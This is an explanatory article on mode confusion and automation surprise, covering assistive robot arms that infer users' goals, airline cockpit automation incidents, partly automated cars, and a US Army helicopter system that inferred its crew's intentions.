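# Mode confusion and automation surprise in assistive robots that act on inferred goals

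## What mode confusion is and how an inferred goal can cause it

Mode confusion occurs when a machine is in a different mode from the one its user believes it is in. A mode is a state that determines how the machine responds to input, so the same button or lever can do different things in different modes. Human-factors researchers began studying the problem closely in the late 1980s, as airliners acquired flight computers that could change mode by themselves.

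Assistive robots raise the same problem in a less obvious form. People with motor impairments use joysticks to steer robot arms and powered wheelchairs, often with help from software. Shared control means that a person and a machine both steer the same device. In shared autonomy, a type of shared control, the robot infers what the user is trying to reach and helps them reach it, usually without telling them its guess. The joystick's effect then depends partly on an inferred goal that the user cannot see.

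### Losing track of a mode

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) illustrates the basic problem with a "universal" remote that controls the television, stereo, VCR and cable box. Someone presses the VCR button, starts a film, gets a phone call and hits mute. Nothing happens, because mute is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. The buttons do not stay down and the remote has no display, so the user can only tell which mode it is in by remembering which mode button they pressed last.

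Pressing mute at that point is a mode error, an action that would be right in a different mode. The viewer lacked mode awareness, which means knowing which mode a machine is in and what it will do next because of it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a NASA report on airline pilots, define mode awareness as the ability "to track and to anticipate" the behaviour of automated systems. Anticipating is harder than tracking once a machine can change mode without a command.

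Degani experienced mode confusion in his own car. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator to override the cruise control and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten it was on. At his exit he lifted his foot to coast down the ramp and slow for a curve into a busy intersection. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again, the car surged forward and he lost control of it. Luckily, the intersection was empty.

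The return to automatic speed control was an indirect mode change, meaning one that the user did not command at that moment. The jolt was an automation surprise, which happens when automation does something its user did not expect or fails to do something the user expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the surprise as the end of a longer process. The crew's understanding diverges from what the automation is set up to do, and the crew usually discovers this from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through a target altitude without levelling off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time left to recover.

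Earl Wiener studied cockpit automation as it came into airline service. The questions he heard most from pilots were what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, which was how the crew had got into that mode.

*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) traces mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, the pictures users carry of how a machine works. If "mental model" means knowledge of the rules, an accurate one does not always prevent confusion. Andre and Degani point out that the switches in Degani's car looked the same whether the cruise control was on with no speed set or was waiting to take over again at 40. A driver who knew the system perfectly but did not remember pressing the set button could not have told the two apart.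 Sarter and Woods name both faulty mental models and opaque indications as sources of trouble, and opaque indications matter more for robots that infer goals.

*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) formally defines mode confusion, using a robotic wheelchair as a test case. Users cannot look inside a machine, so the definition refers only to outward behaviour. A mode is the set of safety-relevant things the machine can do or refuse to do from now on. Mode confusion occurs when the machine, as the user perceives it, can do something that is impossible in the user's mental model, or can fail to do something that is certain in that model. A user who knows that they don't know what the machine will do has no false expectation, and so is not surprised.

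### How a robot infers a goal

A shared-autonomy robot starts with a list of candidate goals, the objects or places the user might be heading for. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) assumes that exactly one goal on the list is the user's and that the robot doesn't know which at first. The robot gives each goal g a probability, b(g). Roboticists call these probabilities the robot's belief, and the goal with the highest probability is the inferred goal.

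Each joystick command then counts as evidence, and the robot updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(g) ∝ P(command | position, g) × old b(g)

The robot multiplies the old probability of each goal on the list by the probability that a user with that goal would give this command from this position. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The likelihood has to come from somewhere, and it comes from a model of the user. The usual assumption, which *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) also describes as typical, is that the user is noisily rational: they mostly, but not always, choose commands that bring them closer to their goal. Papers often call this the Boltzmann-rational model. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, write it as

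P(command | position, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(command, g))

Here Q scores how well a command serves goal g. In their study, commands that bring the arm closer to the goal score higher. The constant β sets how much weight the robot gives each command as evidence of the user's goal. When β is zero, the robot treats the user's commands as random and learns nothing from them. As β grows, the robot's model of the user approaches someone who always picks the best command available. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different score, which rewards progress towards the goal and subtracts a penalty for effort.

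The robot updates its estimate of the user's goal from the user's commands alone. Mullen and colleagues deliberately exclude the robot's own contribution, because otherwise the robot would steer towards the cup and then treat the arm's approach as evidence that the user wanted it.

Finally the robot works out a command of its own, aimed at the goal or goals it rates as likely, and blends it with the user's:

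action = (1 − α) × user + α × robot

The weight α is the robot's share of control over the arm, from 0 (the user has full control) to 1 (the robot does). Mullen and colleagues fixed α at 0.4. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, increase it with the robot's confidence in the inferred goal. Liu and colleagues raise it from 0.4 to at most 0.8, and only once the robot's belief in the goal has passed 0.6 and the arm is getting near the goal. In their system, the robot takes over completely if the user lets go of the joystick.

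### A cup and a tissue

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who reaches for a tissue on a cluttered table while a cup stands in nearly the same direction. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the robot considers only these two goals and starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The user pushes the joystick towards both objects, slightly to the cup's side, so each command is 1.5 times as likely if the goal is the cup as if it is the tissue. The robot leaves the steering to the user until its belief in one goal passes 0.8. From then on, the robot's share of the steering is 0.4, and it keeps moving on its own if the user lets go.

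The first command turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.75 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40. The rest follow in the same way:

| Command | Belief in the cup | Belief in the tissue | Robot's share, α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The user has done the same thing four times, but the fourth time their input has only 60 per cent of the weight in the command. The robot supplies the rest, aimed at the cup. No light comes on to show this, and the arm's path reveals little because a path to the cup starts out much like a path to the tissue. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a similar layout with two bottles, where an arm moving straight up from its starting point could be heading for either one. Liu and colleagues paused a simulated version of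 the task halfway and asked participants which of two goals the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants answered correctly in 54 of 100 trials, about what guessing would give.

The timing of the switch also depends on β, a constant that an engineer sets and the user never sees. Doubling β squares the ratio, raising it from 1.5 to 2.25, so the robot would start to steer at the second command even though the user's joystick input was the same.

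Wiener's questions about cockpit automation also apply at this table: what is it doing, why, and what will it do next? The user can see that the arm is moving towards the objects, but the answers to the other two questions depend on the robot's belief, which the user cannot see. The calculation does not use the user's actual goal, so the robot arrives at 0.84 for the cup whether the user wants the cup or is reaching a little carelessly for the tissue.

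### How far an inferred goal is a mode

The inferred goal fits the definition of a mode because it determines what the same joystick push does. The effect is clearer when the user releases the joystick, which stops the arm after the third command but sends it to the cup after the fourth.

Nobody selects an inferred goal, though. The viewer pressed the VCR button and Degani set the cruise control, so both could in principle have remembered doing so. The user at the table has only four ordinary pushes to remember. The closest equivalent in aviation is the indirect mode change, which, according to Woods and Sarter, can result from the system's interpretation of the pilot's input. Robot arms also have ordinary modes, since a joystick typically controls only some of the arm's directions of movement at a time and the user has to switch between sets of them. But someone or something makes each of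 those switches at a definite moment.

An inferred goal also comes in degrees. Unlike a remote, which is either in VCR mode or not, a robot can hold a belief of 0.60 or 0.77 that the user wants the cup, and in many systems its share of control varies with that belief. Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode by future behaviour, so the mode can change without the user noticing any difference. The arm responds identically to the second and third commands, but at a belief of 0.77 one more push of the same kind makes the robot start steering, while at 0.60 it takes three. Strictly, then, the user has been moving through different modes since the first push. Bredereke and Lankenau allow designers to group states whose differences do not matter for safety, but when steering starts at a threshold, it is hard to say in advance which differences in belief can be ignored.

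Ordinary input can also change the mode, because every push both moves the arm and changes the robot's belief about the goal. After the fourth command, a single push that favours the tissue by the same factor of 1.5 brings the belief in the cup back to 0.77, and the robot stops steering. Eight such pushes in a row would make it steer towards the tissue. Belsare and colleagues counted flips of the inferred goal among 25 participants and found fewer when an interface showed the inferred goal. The controller was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from how people pushed.

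### Right or wrong, known or unknown

Users know their own goals, so a user who also knows which goal the robot has inferred can tell whether it is right. What happens next depends as much on whether the user knows this as on what the robot inferred.

| | The user knows what the robot has inferred | The user does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The inference is right** | Letting go: the robot can finish the task | Needless work: the user keeps steering |
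| **The inference is wrong** | Early correction, while it is still cheap | Surprise: the user finds out when the arm goes the wrong way |

Suppose the user wants the cup. If they know that the robot has inferred this, they can release the joystick after the fourth command, but if they don't, they will keep steering an arm that no longer needs their input. Mullen and colleagues describe such a person as stuck watching the robot for the whole task, unable to tell when it has learned enough for them to step away. Assistive robots are meant for people who tire quickly at a joystick, so this wasted effort matters.

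Now suppose the user wants the tissue. If they know that the robot is heading for the cup, they can push well over to the tissue's far side. One push that is six times as likely for the tissue as for the cup is enough to make the tissue the inferred goal, with a probability of 0.54. A 2020 paper on disambiguation proposes that users give more expressive commands of this kind so that the robot can help them sooner. A user who doesn't know where the robot is heading has no reason to push differently, and finds out only when the arm has visibly veered towards the cup. Liu and colleagues describe these late corrections as the costly ones.

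The user who does not know cannot tell whether they are in the needless-work cell or the surprise cell, so they have to pick one policy for both. Keeping a hand on the joystick throughout protects against surprise, and it is the sensible choice for Bredereke and Lankenau's user who knows that they do not know, but the effort is wasted whenever the robot is right. Letting go saves the effort but risks getting the wrong object. If the robot's 0.84 were accurate, a user who let go after the fourth command would get the wrong object about one time in six. But the figure depends on how good the robot's model of the user is, and it assumes that the user's goal is on the list. A user who wanted a spoon could push the joystick in the same way and produce the same 0.84 for the cup.

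It is hard to say how bad the surprise gets in practice when the robot is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues did not directly test such cases, but they warn that strong, clear assistance could make a wrong inference harder for the user to ignore.

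## Pilots, drivers and automation that changes mode unasked

Aviation has a much longer record of automation surprises than robotics. Pilots have help that users of robot arms usually lack: training on the machine, a display that names the current mode, and a colleague who can check it. They still lose track of the mode, and drivers of partly automated cars now do too.

In an airliner, most automatic mode changes happen in the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its route. On the Boeing 737-300, pilots can type in a whole route with its altitudes and speeds, and the aircraft follows it without further input. They can also dial a single target, such as a heading, into a panel and switch on a mode that brings the aircraft to it. Either way, the mode can change without a command when the aircraft reaches a target or nears a limit that the system protects. The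 system follows fixed rules and, unlike some experimental cockpits, does not try to infer what the crew intends, so a pilot could in principle predict everything it does.

### Surprises on the Boeing 737

In the late 1980s Wiener surveyed pilots of another airliner, the Boeing 757. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft said its automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent said there were modes or features they didn't understand. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe specific incidents. The 135 who replied had flown the type for 944 hours on average. Pilots who had been surprised had the most reason to answer, so the replies are poor evidence of how common surprises were, but they describe the surprises in detail.

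Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Typically, a pilot selected a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its target range, and the system dropped that rate and switched to a different mode. The aircraft could then start to climb or descend at a very different rate without further input from either pilot.

Other surprises came when the automation failed to act. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.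 The dive set off an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

This crew correctly believed that the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the descent mode were all on, but they were wrong about the target value the automation was using. Ten other reports described similar trouble keeping track of which targets were active. Pilots could read targets on the panel at a glance, but those in the computer were sometimes several pages deep. A hidden target is the closest parallel in these cockpits to a robot's inferred goal, since the pilot can know that the automation is steering without knowing where it is heading.

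In six reports, pilots could not get the aircraft out of its landing-approach mode. One crew had already locked on to the runway's guidance beams when a controller told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. They tried the altitude and heading modes, but neither would engage, and they eventually switched off all the automation.

Surveys depend on what pilots remember and choose to report, so Sarter also sat in on fifteen simulator sessions in which ten crews were learning to fly the 737-300. The crews learned the basic operations quickly, and in the later sessions their errors and questions mostly concerned how the parts of the system worked together. For example, the system switches to an altitude-holding mode by itself when the aircraft levels off, so a pilot who wants to go higher has to turn a climb mode back on. Some pilots could describe exactly what the automatic throttle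 does in a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one. The sample was small and the pilots were still in training, but experienced pilots had reported the same difficulties in the survey.

### Why trained pilots lose track

Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the crew gets weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

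In December 2007, a 737-700 captain reported a mode change that neither pilot had commanded to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's program for collecting pilots' accounts of incidents. *Autoflight Audit*, a magazine article on flight automation (Rosenkrans, 2008), quotes the report. The aircraft was turning to a heading of 325 degrees under automatic control when it hit the wake of another aircraft. The jolt switched the automation from the mode that steers to a selected heading into one that does not. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft kept turning until a controller gave them a corrective heading, by which time it was about 70 degrees off course.

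Feedback can be weak even when no information is missing. Sarter and Woods point out that everything a pilot needs may be available somewhere in the cockpit. The pilot still has to find it across several displays and combine it into a picture of what the aircraft will do next, often while busy with something else. Woods and Sarter paraphrase the pilots' complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

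Pilots can fly for years with gaps in their mental model of the automation. Sarter and Woods found that pilots tend to settle on a few familiar ways of using the system and work around the parts they don't understand. Pilots who never use a mode don't find out that they have misunderstood it, and an interface that shows little of what the automation is doing gives them few chances to discover the mistake. Training departments told Woods and Sarter that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

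The problem is worse because changes of route and altitude, which force pilots to move between modes, come mostly in the climb and descent, when the crew is busiest. Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

### Nagoya and the 737 MAX

Most of these surprises end harmlessly. According to Rosenkrans, the airline accident people most often cite for drawing attention to the problem is the April 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people.

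The first officer was flying the approach when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which is for abandoning a landing and so adds thrust and raises the nose. The crew still meant to land, but they switched on the autopilot with go-around mode active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to lower the nose while the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to raise it. The stabiliser is the more powerful control, and by the time the crew disconnected the autopilot it was close to its nose-up limit. When the thrust then increased, the nose pitched up steeply and the aircraft stalled. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later named the conflicting actions of crew and autopilot as a contributing factor.

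A robot arm that blends two commands can get into a milder version of this contest. But the user's push can also change the robot's inferred goal, whereas at Nagoya the first officer's push on the column left the autopilot in go-around mode.

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX without describing it in the pilots' manual. MCAS pushed the nose down by itself when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, after Boeing had told airlines about the function. The two crashes killed 346 people. More careful monitoring can help a pilot notice that a familiar mode has come on, but the Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed.

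### The mode annunciator

The standard remedy is the mode annunciator, a row of short labels on the main flight display that names the active modes. On Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around a label when it changes. On a typical airliner, the labels must cover about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height.

In 2004 Boeing researchers reported that 30 to 40 per cent of these changes go undetected. Rosenkrans, who cites the figure, does not describe the tests behind it, so it is hard to say how far it depends on the situations Boeing chose. A 1995 simulator experiment also suggests that pilots miss these changes. The vertical mode changed without a command while the annunciator showed each change as usual, and 11 of the 12 pilots went significantly off their intended flight path.

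One likely reason is that pilots look at the annunciator when they expect it to change. After pressing a mode button, they have a reason to check that the right label has appeared. They have no such reminder when the mode changes without a command, so they may be looking elsewhere when the green box appears. The Air Transport Association of America, the airlines' trade body, accordingly advised pilots to scan the labels deliberately and not only to confirm their own selections. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that publishes safety guidance, recommends that crews call out every mode change.

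Regulators have tried to make mode changes harder to miss. In 2006 the FAA amended its rule on flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964. In its guidance, the FAA suggests that when a standby mode becomes active, the label should be boxed or flash for perhaps ten seconds. It also suggests sounds for more serious situations. For example, a warning that the autopilot is nearing the limit of what it can correct, which some specialists call "bark before bite", lets the pilot take over before the autopilot disconnects.

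Boeing's designers have also presented a concept that goes further, with seven modes and labels that describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Pilots would no longer need to memorise a set of rules for each mode. Designers of assistive robots face a similar choice between adding an indicator and making the behaviour easier to read. An indicator may work even less well on a robot than in a cockpit, because someone reaching for a cup is looking at the cup rather than the indicator.

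### Who is responsible for a surprise

People disagree about whether pilots or the automation are to blame for missed mode changes, and loose terminology makes the dispute harder to settle. The definition that Rosenkrans quotes covers both pilots who are mistaken about which mode is on and pilots who know the mode but don't understand how it behaves. *Understanding Automation Surprise*, a study by Trippe and Mauro (2015), treats lack of mode awareness, mode confusion and automation surprise as different names for one class of problem. But confusion and surprise don't always occur together. Degani was mistaken about his cruise control well before it surprised him, and an autopilot that disconnects because a sensor has failed can surprise a pilot who had understood everything correctly until then.

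Trippe and Mauro looked at reports that US airline crews filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012. They found 558 that mentioned automation, and in 234 of these the automation had done something the pilots did not expect. Much of what they found seems to point to the pilots:

- In 64 per cent of the 234 cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing.
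- Where the aircraft had gone off course, air traffic control noticed before the pilots did 63 per cent of the time.
- Of the 213 cases with an identifiable trigger, 66 per cent began with something a pilot had done, such as entering a route change wrongly. Faults in the automation or other aircraft systems accounted for 24 per cent.

But in 52 per cent of the cases that began with a pilot's action, the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another 20 per cent they were dealing with an equipment problem. Of all the surprises, 55 per cent came during arrival and approach and 13 per cent in cruise, which fits Wiener's idea of clumsy automation. Trippe and Mauro recommend better training and fewer unnecessary changes of instruction from controllers. They also want displays that show where the automation will take the aircraft, because in many cases it did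 what the pilots had programmed and they could not easily see that they had programmed the wrong thing.

Woods and Sarter describe automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between the crew and the machine. They reject the explanation they tended to hear from designers, that the system had "performed as designed" and the human had behaved erratically. They also reject the view that the problem is too much automation.

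Incident reports alone can't show whether the pilot's monitoring or the aircraft's design was at fault. A pilot who was not watching and a pilot who was watching an uninformative display would both report that the aircraft had drifted off course before they noticed. Pilots also choose what to report, and Sarter and Woods warn that this database leaves out surprises that were not serious enough to threaten safety. The 1995 experiment is more useful, despite its size, because every pilot faced uncommanded changes under controlled conditions. If only one or two of the 12 had gone off path, it would be reasonable to question their monitoring, but 11 did, so it makes more sense to look for the cause in the design.

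The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If inattention is the main cause, telling people to watch more closely should help. If the automation is hard to make sense of, a person can watch it continuously and still be surprised, like the user in the example of the cup and the tissue.

### Cars

Drivers get much less training than pilots and often have only seconds to react. The Dutch research organisation TNO examined the problem in cars for the Dutch government, which is considering whether to test how drivers and automation interact before it approves a vehicle for the road. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing safety standard that looks for dangers in systems working as designed. Starting from the owner's manual, the assessor draws a diagram of every driving mode and every route between modes. The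 assessor then goes through the messages that pass between car and driver on each route and asks whether the recipient could miss or misunderstand them. Road tests follow this analysis.

The team tried this on a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf. They listed eight functions, from unassisted driving to Personal Pilot, which drives the car in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver do something else until the car prompts them to take over. One of the modes in between, Assisted Driving Mode Plus, steers the car while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel.

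BMW's manual describes the hands-off mode as "automatically offered" when conditions are right, which the team took to mean that it would switch itself on. The dashboard actually showed that the mode was ready, and it started only when the driver let go of the wheel. Letting go was a command, much as it is for a user of Liu and colleagues' robot arm, though the BMW displays a message first. The team misread the manual after studying it closely, which most drivers probably never do.

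A test driver switched on Personal Pilot in a traffic queue. Within a few seconds the traffic ahead sped up and the car told him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. "I couldn't press the throttle, it would not accelerate?" he said. His hands were touching the wheel but not gripping it, and in this mode the accelerator has no effect until the driver grips the wheel. In Bredereke and Lankenau's terms, the car failed to do something that was certain in the driver's mental model.

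BMW was following the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which lets a driver switch the system off with the accelerator only while holding the wheel. The driver had pressed the accelerator, as most people would when the car ahead pulls away. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could have responded with a spoken or audible reminder to grip the wheel.

The third problem was a message reading "Personal Pilot ending soon", which appeared as the car neared roadworks. It had no countdown, and the driver took it as an early reminder. The request to take over then came suddenly, with a sound and flashing lights. The driver was watching the road and responded promptly. The team worry about drivers who are looking at a phone when the request comes, but they did not test this.

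These tests show that a careful assessor can find opportunities for mode confusion in a car already on sale. They do not measure how often drivers get confused or how much danger results, and the drivers were testing the car, not a sample of its owners. Van der Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of tests probably missed some triggers, and that slow or wrong reactions, the usual signs of mode confusion, can also come from distraction or a heavy workload.

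In an earlier study, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley recorded six months of her own driving in a Tesla Model S and found that mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for the automatic functions was directly below the indicator lever, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. In a 2020 study, participants believed that their Tesla was steering itself when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. They often found out from the researcher in the car or from the car's behaviour, not from its display. Woods and Sarter's pilots also tended to find out this way. Mode confusion did not lead to a dangerous situation in either driving study.

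In 2025, the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV tried to measure mode confusion more directly. Its researchers paused a virtual-reality driving simulation and asked participants which mode the car was in. Liu and colleagues also used this method, which, unlike waiting for errors, can catch a false belief before anything goes wrong.

### Sharing the steering wheel

All of these cars hand control back and forth. Human-factors researchers call this traded control, where the person and the automation do the same task at different times. If many surprises come from the handovers, one answer is to remove them and have the driver and the automation steer together all the time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether that would work. They had staged this debate for students for ten years, and each keeps his role in the paper.

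Abbink advocates haptic shared control, in which a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the automation's intended path. The driver can go along with the force or push against it without switching anything off. Abbink argues that because drivers continuously feel what the automation is trying to do, they develop a feel for its limits and are already steering when it fails. His main evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment in which researchers cut the automation off without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the wheel stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering went off the road.

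De Winter replies that a force on the wheel can itself leave the driver unsure of the mode. A driver who is already following the automation's chosen path, or who is holding the wheel lightly, feels almost no force and can't tell whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which works on this principle, has status lights for that reason, so the driver again has to notice a display. He also argues that the benefits are small. In one simulator study, drivers were on average 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with the force and 8.7 without it, and they drove about 8 km/h faster with it.

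His other objection applies directly to robots that infer goals. If the driver wants to change lanes while the automation is steering to stay in the lane, the two push against each other. Software that predicts the driver's intention can reduce these conflicts, but de Winter argues that some are inevitable because the predictions are never perfect.

He also thinks that keeping a person in the loop causes deaths in emergencies. He uses results from a simulator study of drivers avoiding a pedestrian to estimate the collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steers correctly 99 per cent of the time and into oncoming traffic the other 1 per cent. He estimates 10 collisions with full automation, 55 with strong guidance through the wheel and 228 with weak guidance. The calculation depends on the 99 per cent figure, although he says automation would still do better at 75 per cent. It also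 concerns a few seconds of emergency steering, when mode awareness hardly matters because the driver has no time to use it.

Petermeijer thinks the choice between traded and haptic control should depend on the surroundings. He prefers traded control on motorways, where the automation can usually give plenty of warning. In more complicated traffic, where it may fail without notice, he prefers a driver who is already steering. He accepts that this is a hypothesis and that few studies have compared the two approaches directly. In one that did, on a test track, the automation steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with haptic control could correct the path without switching it off, and they preferred haptic control even though they had to push against the wheel. Petermeijer also doubts Abbink's central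 claim, because there is little evidence that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel pay attention to the road.

Abbink's argument for shared control relies on the driver feeling the automation's contribution through the wheel. De Winter and his co-authors distinguish this from blending, which the robot arms described earlier use. With ordinary blending, the joystick feels the same whether the robot's share is zero or 0.4. The user steers continuously, as Abbink recommends, but without the force meant to let them feel what the machine is doing.

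## The army helicopter system that inferred what its crew was doing

From the mid-1980s, the US military funded cockpits that, unlike the Boeing 737's, were designed to infer the crew's intentions. The Army's version was the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million program to build a computer aid for the two-person crew of an attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes it as the Army's largest research and development commitment of the time.

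The program followed the Air Force's Pilot's Associate for single-seat fighters, which Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had each demonstrated in simulation by 1991. Both programs started from the complaint that aircraft gave pilots more information than they could absorb in the time they had. An aid that could infer what the pilot was doing could show only the information needed for that task. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, explain that the designers deliberately chose the word "associate" over "assistant" or "drone". An associate could start work unprompted and even interrupt the pilot, but it was supposed to serve the pilot's goals.

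### Working backwards from behaviour

Engineers already had models that predicted what a pilot would do in a given situation. McCoy and Boys, in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, proposed running such a model in reverse for the fighter program. The computer would observe the pilot's behaviour, work out which procedure it belonged to, and infer the pilot's purpose. Robot arms that use Bayes' rule to infer a user's goal also run a predictive model in reverse.

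The helicopter system compared the crew's behaviour with a Task Network, a model of every task the crew could perform in that aircraft and the different ways of performing it. Before take-off, the network also contained the plan for that mission. A pilot's action or an outside event could meet the conditions for starting or finishing a task, so the network kept a running list of the crew's current and next tasks.

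The Crew Intent Estimator checked whether the pilots were still following the plan. If they were not, it matched their actions against templates of other plans and changed the list of active tasks to fit. Miller's example is the Actions on Contact task, the drill for meeting an unexpected enemy. Usually this task started when the helicopter's sensors detected the threat. But the sensors could not detect rifle fire, so the estimator also checked for a pattern of evasive flying, weapon movements and radio calls that suggested someone was shooting at the crew.

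McCoy and Boys point out that when a pilot departs from the plan, the computer may have the wrong goal, or the pilot may have skipped a step or missed important information. In the first case the computer should revise its estimate of the goal, and in the other two it should alert the pilot. A system that mistakes a slip for a change of plan would rearrange the cockpit to support the slip.

### What the estimate did to the cockpit

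The list of active tasks went to the Cockpit Information Manager, the part of the system that controlled what the crew saw. The manager had five jobs besides estimating intent. Miller illustrates them with a two-minute encounter in which the crew, flying towards its objective, meets an enemy and decides to attack.

| Job | What the system decided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Page selection | What to put on each pilot's three screens | A weapons page replaces the copilot's flight page when the attack begins |
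| Symbol selection | Which symbols to show on a page | Enemy positions and the reach of their weapons replace navigation symbols |
| Window placement | Where to put a pop-up window | A window about a recommended firing position moves so that it doesn't cover the enemy on the map |
| Pan and zoom | The area and scale of the map | A wide view of the route changes to a close view of the ground around the threat |
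| Task allocation | Whether a person or the automation does a task | The copilot reports the sighting, or the automation does, with or without the copilot's approval |

For task allocation, the system could choose only among divisions of work that the pilots had approved in advance. It did its other jobs without asking them. The manager worked out a new layout whenever the active tasks changed, though the result was often the same as before. When comparing layouts, it penalized those that put things where pilots did not expect them or changed the display too much. Miller's team also ruled out inventing new kinds of display for each situation, because military pilots train on standard formats and have to read them quickly.

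Even so, these were indirect mode changes. If a copilot looked for the flight page and found the weapons page, the system had switched pages without being asked, based on what it inferred the crew was trying to do.

### Four buttons

Miller's team let the crew see what the system had inferred, which earlier associate systems had not done. Each pilot had four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of the main instrument panel. They showed, in words, the system's inferences about the current phase of the mission, the pilot's most important task, the copilot's and its own. If one was wrong, the pilot could press the button and select a different task, which a mode annunciator does not allow.

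Pilots could also switch off any of the display behaviours on a page called TAILOR, before or during a flight. Switching off page selection stops all automatic page changes, including the useful ones, while correcting the inferred task keeps the help running and directs it to the right task. The buttons did not show which other tasks the system had considered.

The designers had practical reasons for this. Pilots had found that early versions of the system helped far too readily. The designers had also noticed that helicopter crews spent nearly a third of their time telling each other their intentions and plans, and they wanted the computer to join that exchange in a simple form. For example, a crew could tell it in flight that they did not mean to attack and that it should stop helping them do so.

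Miller and Dorneich add that pilots must have final authority over their aircraft because they are responsible for what it does. Many pilots would not use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could override it. For unmanned aircraft there is also a legal reason, since the laws of war require a human to authorise the use of force. Miller and Dorneich accept that pilots must give up some control if the automation is to save any work. They caution designers of later systems against relying too heavily on inferred intent.

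### What eight pilots thought of it

In February and March 1998, four crews of two pilots tested the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. The pilots averaged 13.9 hours in the classroom and 10.8 in the simulator beforehand. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half with the associate and half without it. The cockpit had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment with and without the associate, so the baseline was a modern cockpit that did not track the crew's tasks.

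The pilots rated the system on scales from 1 to 5, and Miller's team had set an average of 3.5 as the pass mark. Three of the four display behaviours reached it. The problems seem to have been with the windows and the map, since the team planned to make window placement more accurate and predictable and to allow finer control of the map's position and scale. Pilots said they overrode or corrected the behaviours somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then", and did so least often for symbol selection.

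The intent estimator sometimes missed the need to start Actions on Contact and sometimes started it unnecessarily. Pilots rated how often it started the task when it should have at 4.15, slightly above "frequently" but short of "always". They rated how often it started the task when they meant to continue past the threat at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The team planned to make the system better at not starting the task during a deliberate attack.

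Pilots tolerated these errors well. They rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some complained of too little training with them. They found the Cockpit Information Manager almost always predictable. Average workload on a standard questionnaire was 46 points with the associate and 57 without it. All eight pilots left every display behaviour switched on throughout their full missions. However, they were there to evaluate the system and might have been less patient with it in service.

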